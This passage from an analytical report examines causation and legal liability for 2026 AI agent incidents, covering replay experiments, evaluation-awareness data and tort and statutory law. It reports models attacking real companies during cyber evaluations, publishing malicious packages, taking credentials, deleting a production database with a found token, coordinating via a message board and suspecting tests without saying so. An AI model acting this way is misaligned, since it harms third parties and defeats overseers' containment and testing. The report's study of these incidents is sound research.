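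For the early result, Anthropic put the warning into the model's own reasoning, whereas AISI changed the information available to the model. A model that has apparently just warned itself may be more careful than one that reads the same fact in a file. The 84% therefore applies to the model's failure to consider the harm, which is part of its own conduct. It doesn't measure how much AISI could have helped by giving better information at the start. Running AISI's clarifications from Anthropic's early points would test that directly.

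Bot Mutiny also lists the limitations Anthropic gave for its method. The replays may not match the original environment, and a Claude model simulated the tool outputs. Anthropic also relied on language models to classify the results and could not check all the classifications by hand.

### Why newer models attacked less

Anthropic also ran the replays with newer models, including Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and an internal research model. These models started the attack in 0% to 13% of replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5, so the excess fraction for choosing Mythos 5 over one of them is at least 84%. However, the newer models were continuing from Mythos 5's transcript, which they might never have produced.

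AISI avoided that difficulty with a second experiment. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model works on a security challenge after several failed attempts, and counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. They also recorded the main reason each model gave when it didn't go through with an attack.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
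|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

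Two of the low rates are less reassuring than they look. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver anything, mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so its rate might have been different with an easier target. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for its long reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs, and AISI thinks it could have attacked more often in longer tests.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests improved alignment training may have contributed to the newer Anthropic models' better results. But AISI can't rule out that these models were cautious because they recognised a test. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the runs examined for this, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. But when asked afterwards, Mythos 5 identified the purpose as at least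 partly an alignment test in 45% of cases, so a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

The disagreement affects the causal finding. Suppose a newer model begins the attack in 13% of replays but would have done so in 40% of real situations, because it behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. The excess fraction for choosing Mythos 5 would then fall from 84% to (0.83 − 0.40) / 0.83 = 52%. The 40% figure is hypothetical, but the published replays don't rule it out.

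A replay's attack rate can also be too high if the model thinks its environment is fake, because it may attack in the belief that nobody can get hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so AISI left it out of the main analysis of the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol said this in 24% of runs, and each of the other models in fewer than 10%.

Better measurements of awareness alone won't settle this. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of audit transcripts for Anthropic's later model Mythos 5.2 scored high for evaluation awareness, against 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. A high score means that signs of awareness inside the model appear connected to a choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates which way the awareness changes behaviour, or by how much. An investigator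 could try to estimate this by replaying one model in several copies of the incident, some with obvious signs of a test and others with as few as possible. For now, the evidence supports a finding that newer models attacked less in replays, but not the stronger finding that a newer model would have prevented the incident.

### What the original runs can tell us

The July test offers a comparison that needs no replays. Anthropic counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol ran 35 times, according to XenoSpectrum, and took such actions in one run. So:

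p1 = 9 / 43 = 20.9%

p0 = 1 / 35 = 2.9%

excess fraction = (20.9 − 2.9) / 20.9 = 86%

AISI was measuring how well the models could attack and had no reason to equalise the conditions for comparing their unsanctioned actions. If it had run a clean experiment, we could say that at least 86% of the Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions would not have had them under GPT-5.6 Sol. But some runs had faulty instructions that put the intended route off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of the 10 runs where it received them. If Mythos 5 got the faulty instructions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, part of the gap between the models could come from AISI's prompts.

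The runs also influenced one another, since later agents found and used what earlier agents had left behind. If four of the nine harmful Mythos 5 runs went wrong only for that reason, leaving them out of the harmful count reduces p1 to 5 / 43 = 11.6% and the excess fraction to 75%. The GPT-5.6 Sol figure is also fragile, because two more harmful runs would have raised p0 to 3 / 35 = 8.6% and cut the original excess fraction to 59%.

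AISI's simulated scenarios give (60 − 7) / 60 = 88% for the same two models, on a different measure. Because both models were tested on the same scenarios, this is much better evidence that the choice of model mattered. The close agreement with 86% is probably partly luck.

### OpenAI's evidence about the scaffold and the tasks

AISI and Anthropic mostly changed the model or what it had read, while OpenAI has evidence about the scaffold. The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran without the system prompts and safeguards of OpenAI's products. With the production harness (the software that runs the agent's loop) and production prompt, infrastructure compromise fell to under 1% of the baseline.

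The excess fraction, 1 − p0 / p1, is therefore above 99% for the evaluation set-up, whatever the baseline rate was. The comparison shows that the scaffold greatly changed how the models behaved, but not whether the harness or the prompt was responsible, because both changed together. It also doesn't rule out the models as a cause, since a different model in the original scaffold might have scored just as well.

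A relative figure alone doesn't show how much risk remains. If the baseline were 50%, 1% of it would be 5 runs in 1,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so at that rate dozens could still have compromised something.

OpenAI's figures on the tasks are weaker evidence. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700: (93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47.

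That association is striking, but it did not come from an experiment. An agent that solves its task quickly has no reason to look for help and less time to come across the board, so longer runs would produce some of the association even if impossible tasks had no special effect on a model's conduct. Some of the 198 tasks may also have been very hard rather than impossible. In addition, the figure measures discussion, while the harm was an attack. A replay could better test whether impossibility matters by giving the same agents a solvable and an impossible version of each task, with the same message board and time limit.

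### Automated attribution

Replays are expensive, so some researchers have tried having a language model read the log of a failed run and name the cause. The Who&When benchmark tests this on multi-agent systems. Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita* that the best methods that relied on a model's judgement picked the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. The benchmark dates from 2025, and current models would probably do better. But even a method with a perfect score would identify only the agent and the step where things went wrong, not whether the model, the scaffold or the operator caused the error.

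Benchmarks that accept only one culprit are also poorly suited to overdetermined harms. If two agents each sent a command that alone would have deleted a table, the benchmark's answer has to leave one of them out.

Du and Chen designed Audita to handle such cases. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on, which makes the record hard to forge. After a harm, Audita discards messages whose effects never reached the harm, which deals with preemption. It tests the remaining messages with Halpern's 2015 definition of causation and grades each by how much else would have had to change to prevent the harm. If two commands were each sufficient to cause the harm, each gets a grade of one half. A required command that nobody sent can also count as a cause.

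Audita then reruns the system without each proposed cause, and reports a cause only if removing it lowers the risk of harm by at least a preset margin. The rerun can be exact if the investigator has the model's weights, fixes the random seed and tool versions, and processes one run at a time. For a model on a company's servers, the rerun becomes a statistical comparison like AISI's, with a score for how closely its actions match the recorded ones.

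Audita cut a judging model's attribution error to about a third in tests on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. Du and Chen also built a benchmark from public records of robot accidents, on which Audita recovered the causes they had planted. It assigned no blame for genuine accidents, whereas the judging models always blamed someone. These results show that rerunning the agent identifies causes better than reading alone when the structure of the incident is known. Real incidents are harder because the investigator must also work out that structure.

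Audita's most demanding assumption is that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel, but in the Hugging Face case they communicated through a package store that nobody had meant for messages. Audita also has difficulty with standing conditions, such as the credentials in the deleted-table case, which came from a decision in January rather than a message on the day of the incident. It might identify the credentials as a cause if the operator had registered a duty to keep the agent's access narrow. Otherwise, it would probably trace the loss to the commands and miss C.

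### Retired models and contributors that interact

Replaying an incident requires access to the original model. Mythos 5 was still available in October, so AISI and Anthropic could both run it, but OpenAI had deactivated the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Another model is a poor substitute because rates in the same scenarios range from 0% to 60% across models. Even with the original model, an ordinary replay can change what the model reads but not what it learned in training. OpenAI writes that its research agents had trained while the first message board was active. To find out whether that training led them to set up another board in July, OpenAI would have to train a version of the model without it.

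The other difficulty comes from changing one contributor at a time. A replay of that kind is a but-for test, so it misses duplicative causes in the same way. Suppose a model tends to delete tables without checking, and the scaffold's system prompt also tells agents to save time by skipping checks. The investigator needs four sets of runs to test both, one for each combination of model and scaffold. These invented rates show two ways it could turn out:

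| Model | Scaffold | Deletion rate if either fault is enough | Deletion rate if it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 60% | 60% |
| More careful | Original | 57% | 6% |
| Original | Safer prompt | 54% | 6% |
| More careful | Safer prompt | 3% | 3% |

If either fault is enough to cause the incident, replacing only the model gives an excess fraction of 5% and replacing only the prompt gives 10%, but replacing both gives 95%. An investigator who tested only the single replacements would wrongly conclude that neither fault mattered much. If the incident requires both faults, each replacement alone gives 90%. Two investigators who each tested a different replacement could then publish conflicting findings from good data, one naming the model as the cause and the other naming the scaffold.

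AISI's replays already cross the model with the information in its summary, and investigators could do the same with OpenAI's production and evaluation scaffolds. The number of runs grows quickly with more contributors. Testing every combination of the six in the deleted-table case would take 64 versions, or 1,600 runs at 25 each. That is fewer than the 2,250 runs behind AISI's figure for ten models, but few companies would pay for them. A smaller plan is to change each contributor alone, then change together those that could stand in for each other, here T with P and G with R. With the unchanged version, that makes nine versions and 225 runs.

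## Deciding which causes a party must answer for

The NESS test is so broad that even the decision to found the company that wrote the scaffold would count as a cause of the deleted table. If everyone who caused a harm were liable for it, liability would have almost no limit. Courts therefore apply proximate cause as a second test.

In a negligence claim, the court decides near the end which causes a party must answer for. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill discussed below, lists the elements under California law. The defendant must have had a duty to take care and breached it, and the breach must have been the proximate or legal cause of the injury. Wright separates natural causation, legal responsibility and ultimate liability, and puts proximate cause under legal responsibility. On that view the name "proximate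 cause" is misleading, because a court that finds no proximate cause has usually decided that a party need not answer for something it helped to cause. The American Law Institute takes the same view in its Restatement Third of Torts, an influential summary of US law, and prefers the heading "scope of liability".

### Foreseeable harm

In 1951 engineers on the *Wagon Mound*, a ship in Sydney Harbour, carelessly spilled furnace oil into the water. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the crew could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council, then a final court of appeal for Australian cases, held that the ship's charterer did not have to pay for the fire damage, because a careless party answers only for kinds of damage that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Under the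 older rule from *Re Polemis* (1921), the charterer would have had to pay for all the damage that the spill directly caused.

The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued, and in 1966 the same court found in their favour. Their evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have seen a small risk of fire, and shutting off the oil would have cost nothing. The wharf's owner had had good reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable, because its own men had been welding above the oil. If the fire was foreseeable, the owner had been careless too, which at the time would have defeated its claim.

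The spill caused the fire equally in both cases. Only the evidence about what the crew should have known differed, which is a strong reason to agree with Wright that the foreseeability test isn't about causation. Hart and Honoré partly disagreed. They thought some of the limits on responsibility were causal, because people who blame a loss on the thief rather than on whoever left the door open believe they are talking about causes. Moore goes further and holds that causation itself weakens along a chain. But foreseeability depends on what a party could have known beforehand, which replaying the agent can't show.

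An operator that sues a developer may be in the wharf owner's position. The more evidence it presents that the model was known to delete things carelessly, the harder it becomes for the operator to explain why it gave the model production credentials.

The kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the way it comes about usually need not be. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unforeseeable explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, the Court of Appeal rejected a worker's claim. A cover had slipped into a vat of molten liquid, and an unknown chemical reaction made the liquid erupt over him. A splash would have been foreseeable and would also have burned him, but the court treated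 the eruption as a different kind of accident. The two decisions are hard to reconcile except by saying that the first court described the harm broadly and the second narrowly.

### Harm within the risk

Section 29 of the Restatement limits a party's liability to harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. In its best-known illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot someone, so the hunter isn't liable for the broken toe. English judges had reasoned similarly in *Gorris v Scott* (1874), where a shipowner failed to provide the animal pens that the law required and a storm washed some sheep overboard. The claim failed because the pens were meant to prevent disease.

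To apply the test to the deleted table, we first ask why it was careless to give the agent production credentials. It was careless because the agent might damage or expose live data, and losing the table falls within that risk. But suppose the deletion set off an alert, and an engineer hurrying to the office crashed a car. The credentials would be a factual cause of the crash, but the operator would probably not have to answer for it, because people don't restrict credentials to prevent road accidents.

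This test suits incident work because the investigator can often find the risk written down. For example, a security policy that requires narrow credentials usually includes the reason.

### Acts that come in between

Sometimes another cause comes between the careless conduct and the harm. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, a free, deliberate and informed human act intended to bring about the harm breaks the causal chain from the earlier conduct. Someone who drops a cigarette in dry bracken causes the forest fire even if a breeze spreads it, but if the flames are dying and a second person pours petrol on them, the second person causes the fire. An extraordinary coincidence can also break the chain, but someone else's ordinary carelessness generally does not.

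The rule has an exception for parties whose job was to guard against the deliberate act. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a house unlocked and had to pay for what a thief stole from it, although the thief acted freely and deliberately. *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) is closer to a sandbox failure. Officers in charge of young offenders on an island went to bed, and the offenders took a yacht and damaged another one while escaping. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable, since damage to nearby boats was a very likely result of leaving the offenders unguarded.

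The Restatement applies its risk test here too, so a later act relieves the earlier party of responsibility only if the resulting harm lies outside the risks that made the earlier conduct wrongful.

### Is the agent's action an intervening cause?

Hart and Honoré wrote about human acts, so their rule does not directly cover an agent that does something nobody planned. A court could treat the agent's action in at least three ways, and the answer depends heavily on which it picks:

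| The agent's action is treated like | Does it relieve the party behind it? |
|---|---|
| The party's own act, carried out with a tool | No, because nothing comes in between |
| The behaviour of an animal or a force of nature | Only if it was extraordinary or the harm lay outside the risk |
| A free human act | Often, unless the party had a duty to prevent that act |

The third treatment has little support. A model has no legal personality and no money, so the victim would have nobody to sue. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and treated the chatbot's words as part of the airline's website. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat AI agents as independent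 actors.

The dispute is therefore between the first two rows. The case for holding the parties responsible is that people buy agents because agents choose their own means, so a party that profits from this should expect an agent to sometimes choose a means the party didn't foresee. Safeguards such as sandboxes, approval steps and narrow credentials also exist largely because agents may do unplanned things. If a party carelessly leaves one out, the unplanned action is the risk that made leaving it out careless, as theft was in the decorator's case.

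*Hughes* supports this side as well. In the PocketOS incident, according to Brinsa, the coding agent was working in a staging environment (a copy for testing) when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the production database. Losing data to an agent with access to a powerful token is a familiar kind of harm, even if the operator never imagined this sequence of events.

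But almost any harm is foreseeable if we describe it vaguely enough. "The agent might do something harmful" covers every harm an agent could cause, so a foreseeability test based on that description would exclude nothing. A defendant would cite *Doughty* and argue that deceiving strangers, for example, is a different kind of event from a botched deletion, even if both begin with a missing permission check. The defendant could add that nobody had seen the behaviour before.

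Foreseeability also varies from party to party. If a developer saw a tendency in training but never published it, the resulting action could be foreseeable to the developer and a surprise to a small company that deployed the model. The argument that a behavior was novel also weakens with time. By May 2025, the Assembly committee's analysis already described a boat-racing program that scored points by crashing in circles, and a test in which GPT-4 hired a worker and lied about being human. Since the summer of 2026, it has been very hard for a company testing cyber agents to call an escape unforeseeable. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

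A party that omitted a containment measure will rarely escape liability by pointing to what the agent did. The novelty of the agent's behaviour is a better defence for a party further from the harm, or for one that took every reasonable precaution, though the claim against a careful party may fail earlier because there was no breach of duty. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. If it isn't, imposing liability without fault would be more honest than stretching the meaning of "foreseeable".

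Human decisions can also come between a party's conduct and the harm. In the deleted-table case, the scaffold supplier might argue that it is not responsible for the missing confirmation step because the operator chose the reviewer setting. This argument looks weak, assuming the missing step was a factual cause. The operator chose the setting deliberately but did not intend to lose the table, and suppliers know that customers switch off approvals that annoy them.

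### The four Anthropic evaluation incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. All were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model tries to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an evaluation company, had built the environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration, which neither company knew about at the time, to a misunderstanding between them. Anthropic was both the developer and the operator, and Irregular supplied part of the scaffold.

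| Model | What it did | What it took the target to be |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and several hundred rows of data from a company whose name matched the fictional target's | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | A simulation, despite strong evidence against it |
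| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | A simulation at first; it stopped when it concluded the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet examined in depth |

Factual causation is fairly easy to establish for the open connection. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so the misconfiguration passes the but-for test.

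It also easily passes the risk test. The models had been told to attack something, and they ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In July Anthropic wrote of this practice, "That is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." An attack on an outsider is the risk that containment exists to prevent. Irregular could hardly argue that such an attack was an extraordinary event, given the models' instructions, but it could argue that Anthropic should have checked the connection.

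Anthropic, in turn, probably could not treat the misconfiguration as an intervening cause. A partner's mistake is ordinary carelessness, and Anthropic lists precautions it could have taken, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on the environment's configuration as a single layer of defence, without a second layer to guard against its failure.

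Even if a court treated the models like people, under Hart and Honoré's rule a model's act would relieve an earlier party of responsibility only if the act was informed. A human tester who attacked a real company after an employer had said that the network was sealed would not be acting on full information, and the employer could not use the tester's mistake as an excuse. This argument is strongest for the research model, which stopped once it realised that the company was real. Anthropic suspects that even this was luck, since the model carried on in most reruns. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed it had permission. None of the prompts clearly stated which systems were off limits. Such a statement would probably have helped, because Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often in reruns with clues that the attack was unauthorised.

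Mythos 5 is a harder case. In July, Anthropic took the model's statements about being in a simulation largely at face value, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In September, it withdrew the claim that the model had believed this. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. So the false statement in the prompt may have mattered less than it first appeared to, and Anthropic's conduct as a developer may have mattered more.

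One training decision shows how the two filters can give different results. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without. It released the version without the exercises. Its evaluations had found that version slightly worse on alignment, but within normal variation between training runs, and employees found it more usable. Anthropic now says that removing the exercises was a mistake that likely contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for Mythos 5 (lower is better). If that finding holds, the decision may well have been a factual cause of the attack. Whether Anthropic should answer for it depends on what a careful developer would have concluded from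 the weaker evidence available at the time.

However, Anthropic had seen milder signs. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had recklessly searched for users' credentials, and the company had described such behaviour in its published documentation. Its tests did not include an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. A claimant would argue that the incident involved the same kind of harm on a larger scale, and Anthropic could answer that its severity was new.

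The security company in the Mythos 5 case raises a further problem, because the model didn't know the company existed. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway staff helped a passenger aboard, a package of fireworks fell and exploded, and scales some distance away toppled onto a bystander. New York's highest court rejected her claim because the staff could not have expected to endanger her. But anyone who publishes a malicious software package in a public registry can expect strangers to install it, even without knowing which ones. The company's scanner apparently treated packages from the registry as safe to install, which might reduce what the company could recover but would be unlikely to defeat its claim.

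Anthropic's September assessment calls the configuration error "the proximate cause" of the incidents. In engineering the phrase often means the immediate trigger, and Anthropic next describes the models' behaviour as a second failure. A lawyer could easily misread the phrase to mean that the party behind the configuration must answer for the harm. No court has ruled on whether it must, and Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

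### California's bar on blaming the AI

A California statute bars one version of the intervening-cause argument. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Baker Botts, a law firm, gives the effective date as 1 January 2026. The wording covers developers, operators and most scaffold builders.

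In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee said it knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully, and gave Air Canada as an example of one who had tried. Business groups feared that courts would read the ban as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence that bore on causation or another party's fault. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025, and the enacted text expressly preserves other defences, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and evidence of other parties' comparative fault.

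It is unclear whether an operator's argument that its agent's behaviour was so unforeseeable that it broke the chain of causation counts as the banned defence or the permitted evidence. The Assembly committee's analysis, written before the amendment, quotes a view that the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably. The final text seems to allow the argument as long as it concerns what the defendant could have known. A company can't argue that the agent caused the harm instead of the company, but it can still argue that no careful company would have expected this kind of harm. Courts will have to decide how much of the second argument is the first one reworded.

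The statute doesn't create liability without fault either. A claimant must still prove every element of the claim, and the developer, scaffold supplier and operator can still blame one another.

### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so it does not apply to the incidents of summer 2026.

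The directive counts software as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product must compensate an injured person even without proof that the manufacturer was careless, and a company that sells somebody else's agent under its own name counts as a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and a model inside an agent would probably count as a component. If several of these companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

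Under these rules, an agent's unplanned action counts as the product's behaviour, so it is a possible sign of a defect and not an outside event. The European Union also departs from Hart and Honoré on deliberate acts by outsiders. If the product was defective, only the injured person's fault can reduce the manufacturer's liability, so a third party's conduct, such as an attack through a security weakness, does not reduce it.

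The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but courts will presume some of this:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The defect |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this damage | The defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The defect |
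| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or the link is likely | Whichever was too difficult to prove, or both |

The directive's explanatory text cites the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of difficult proof. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with replays showing that the agent would have done the same damage without the alleged defect.

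A manufacturer can escape liability on grounds of novelty only if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew, so published research on misbehaving agents would count against the manufacturer. Member states may remove this defence for some kinds of product.

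The deleted-table company could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. They can claim only for injury, property damage or the loss of data that are not used for professional purposes. A person whose agent deleted the family photographs could have a claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that money lost by an agent isn't covered on its own, and that JPMorgan leaves such losses to the customer.

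Operators mostly fall outside the directive too, unless they built the agent or sell it under their own name. Claims against them depend on national fault rules. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to make those claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want a new liability law, while centre-right members consider the AI Act sufficient.

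### The lawsuits of 2026

No court appears to have decided yet whether an agent's unplanned action breaks the chain of causation. The closest ruling of 2026 concerned text rather than an action. In June, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). That defence resembles an intervening-act argument because it shifts responsibility to the person who relied on the summary.

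The Hugging Face attack has led to the first pleadings on this question. On 29 September a public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California state court. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the nonprofit's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and failed to restrain them.

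If the nonprofit can prove that knowledge, the novelty argument largely fails. OpenAI's own timeline helps the nonprofit, because agents had reached the internet in May and staff had investigated an alert in June. OpenAI could reply that agents misusing its own package store did not make an attack on another company foreseeable. *Hughes* and *Doughty* differ on the same question of how broadly to describe the foreseeable harm. The broader description seems more reasonable here, because the sandbox was meant to keep hacking agents away from everyone else's systems.

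In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) stresses that the companies' models acted without human intervention. The plaintiffs cite this autonomy as evidence of poor control. AB 316 would prevent the companies from using it as a defence. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of lacking proper safeguards and obstructing investigations.

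These cases may not settle much about proximate cause. The advocacy groups want an injunction, which is a court order about future conduct. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff has to show that it lost its own money or property because of the practice. A damages claim by a company that an agent had broken into would test the intervening-cause question much more directly.

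## Choosing which cause the report names first

Investigators may agree on every cause of an incident and on who is accountable for each, but still disagree about which cause to name in the first sentence of the summary. Philosophers use the term "causal selection" for singling out one of many causes as "the cause" and treating the others as background.

Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, describe the "egalitarian" concept of causation common in metaphysics, under which everything an effect depends on is equally one of its causes. For example, an email goes out because its author clicked "send", but also because electricity reached the laptop. If that is right, the facts alone don't make any cause the main one, and which one to name first depends on what the speaker and the audience care about. Franklin-Hall, in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal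 Economy*, writes that most people since Mill have thought that only a pragmatic answer like this is possible, but proposes a more principled one, a trade-off between abstraction and stability. Roughly, the best explanation leaves out as much detail as it can while still holding when circumstances vary.

An investigator can live with the pragmatic answer. It does mean that the lead cause is somebody's decision, not something the evidence delivers.

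### What people pick out

Hart and Honoré thought that when people call something the cause, they pick whatever was abnormal or a deliberate human act. People don't call oxygen the cause of an ordinary house fire, because it is always there, but they would call an oxygen leak the cause of a fire in a factory that has to keep oxygen away from a process.

Germund Hesslow argued in *The problem of causal selection* (1988) that people are always explaining a difference between one case and another. If one barn burned and its neighbour didn't, the cause is whatever differed between them. R. G. Collingwood argued in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940) that people look for the condition they could have changed. When a car skids on a bend and overturns, the driver names taking the bend too fast as the cause, the road surveyor names the road surface, and the manufacturer names the car's design.

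In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) try to explain why moral judgements affect causal ones. *Causal selection and causal decision theory* (McHugh, 2024) reproduces a well-known story from this literature, in which a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not, though both do. One Monday an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem, although it would also have been avoided if the assistant had not taken a pen.

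Hitchcock and Knobe count both what usually happens and what ought to happen as norms. People naturally imagine the abnormal thing replaced by the normal one, so they picture the professor obeying the rule and see the professor's act as what made the difference. This is often useful because it directs attention to something that needs fixing. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, similarly use norms to explain why people blame one omission out of thousands.

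*Two types of typicality* (2012) reports experiments suggesting that when people call somebody a cause, they are judging responsibility rather than how unusual the person's conduct was. If so, a report that names a party's conduct first will sound like an accusation, even if its author only meant to describe a mechanism.

### Four lead causes for one table

The rules give different answers in the deleted-table case once a few more facts are added. The model checks for other users of a table in 98 of 100 similar tasks. The operator gives all its tools production credentials and has no policy against doing so. The scaffold's supplier promised in its contract that the scaffold would hold every deletion for approval, but the scaffold has never done so.

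| Rule | Lead cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name what was unusual | V, the model's failure to check | Everything else was as it always is |
| Name the broken norm | G, the missing confirmation step | The supplier had promised one |
| Name what the operator could control | C, the production credentials | Narrowing them would have saved the table without anyone else's help |
| Name the last thing a person did | T, the employee's task | The other human decisions came months earlier |

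Hesslow's rule could give V or C, depending on the comparison. It gives C, the credentials, if we compare the company with one that ran the same agent on a test copy, and V if we compare it with the same company using a more careful model.

All four are causes under the NESS test, but they aren't equally helpful to a reader who wants to prevent a repeat. Correcting only G or only T would still have left the company without its table. Under the first rule, readers would also overlook the credentials because the operator is careless with all of them, so the rule rewards bad habits.

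The result of the rule about control depends heavily on who applies it. The developer would name V. The supplier owns P and G, and setting both to 0 gives 1 × 1 × max(1, 0) × max(0, 1) = 1, so it could not have saved the table by changing what it controls. The supplier could therefore apply the rule honestly and leave itself out, even though it broke its promise.

### How people assign causes to AI

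*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on which party people pick as the cause. English speakers in the UK and US read a short story about an AI that hacked bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how far it could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party. The effect size d below is the average gap between two ratings divided by the standard deviation of that gap. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

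In the first study, 50 people read about an AI that decided by itself to hack a bank after a user asked it to "generate money quickly". Participants rated the AI as more of a cause than the user (80 against 42, d = 0.78), more to blame (78 against 45, d = 0.66) and better able to foresee the loss (68 against 38, d = 0.69). They also thought the loss would have been less likely without the AI than without the user (16 against 38, d = 0.60).

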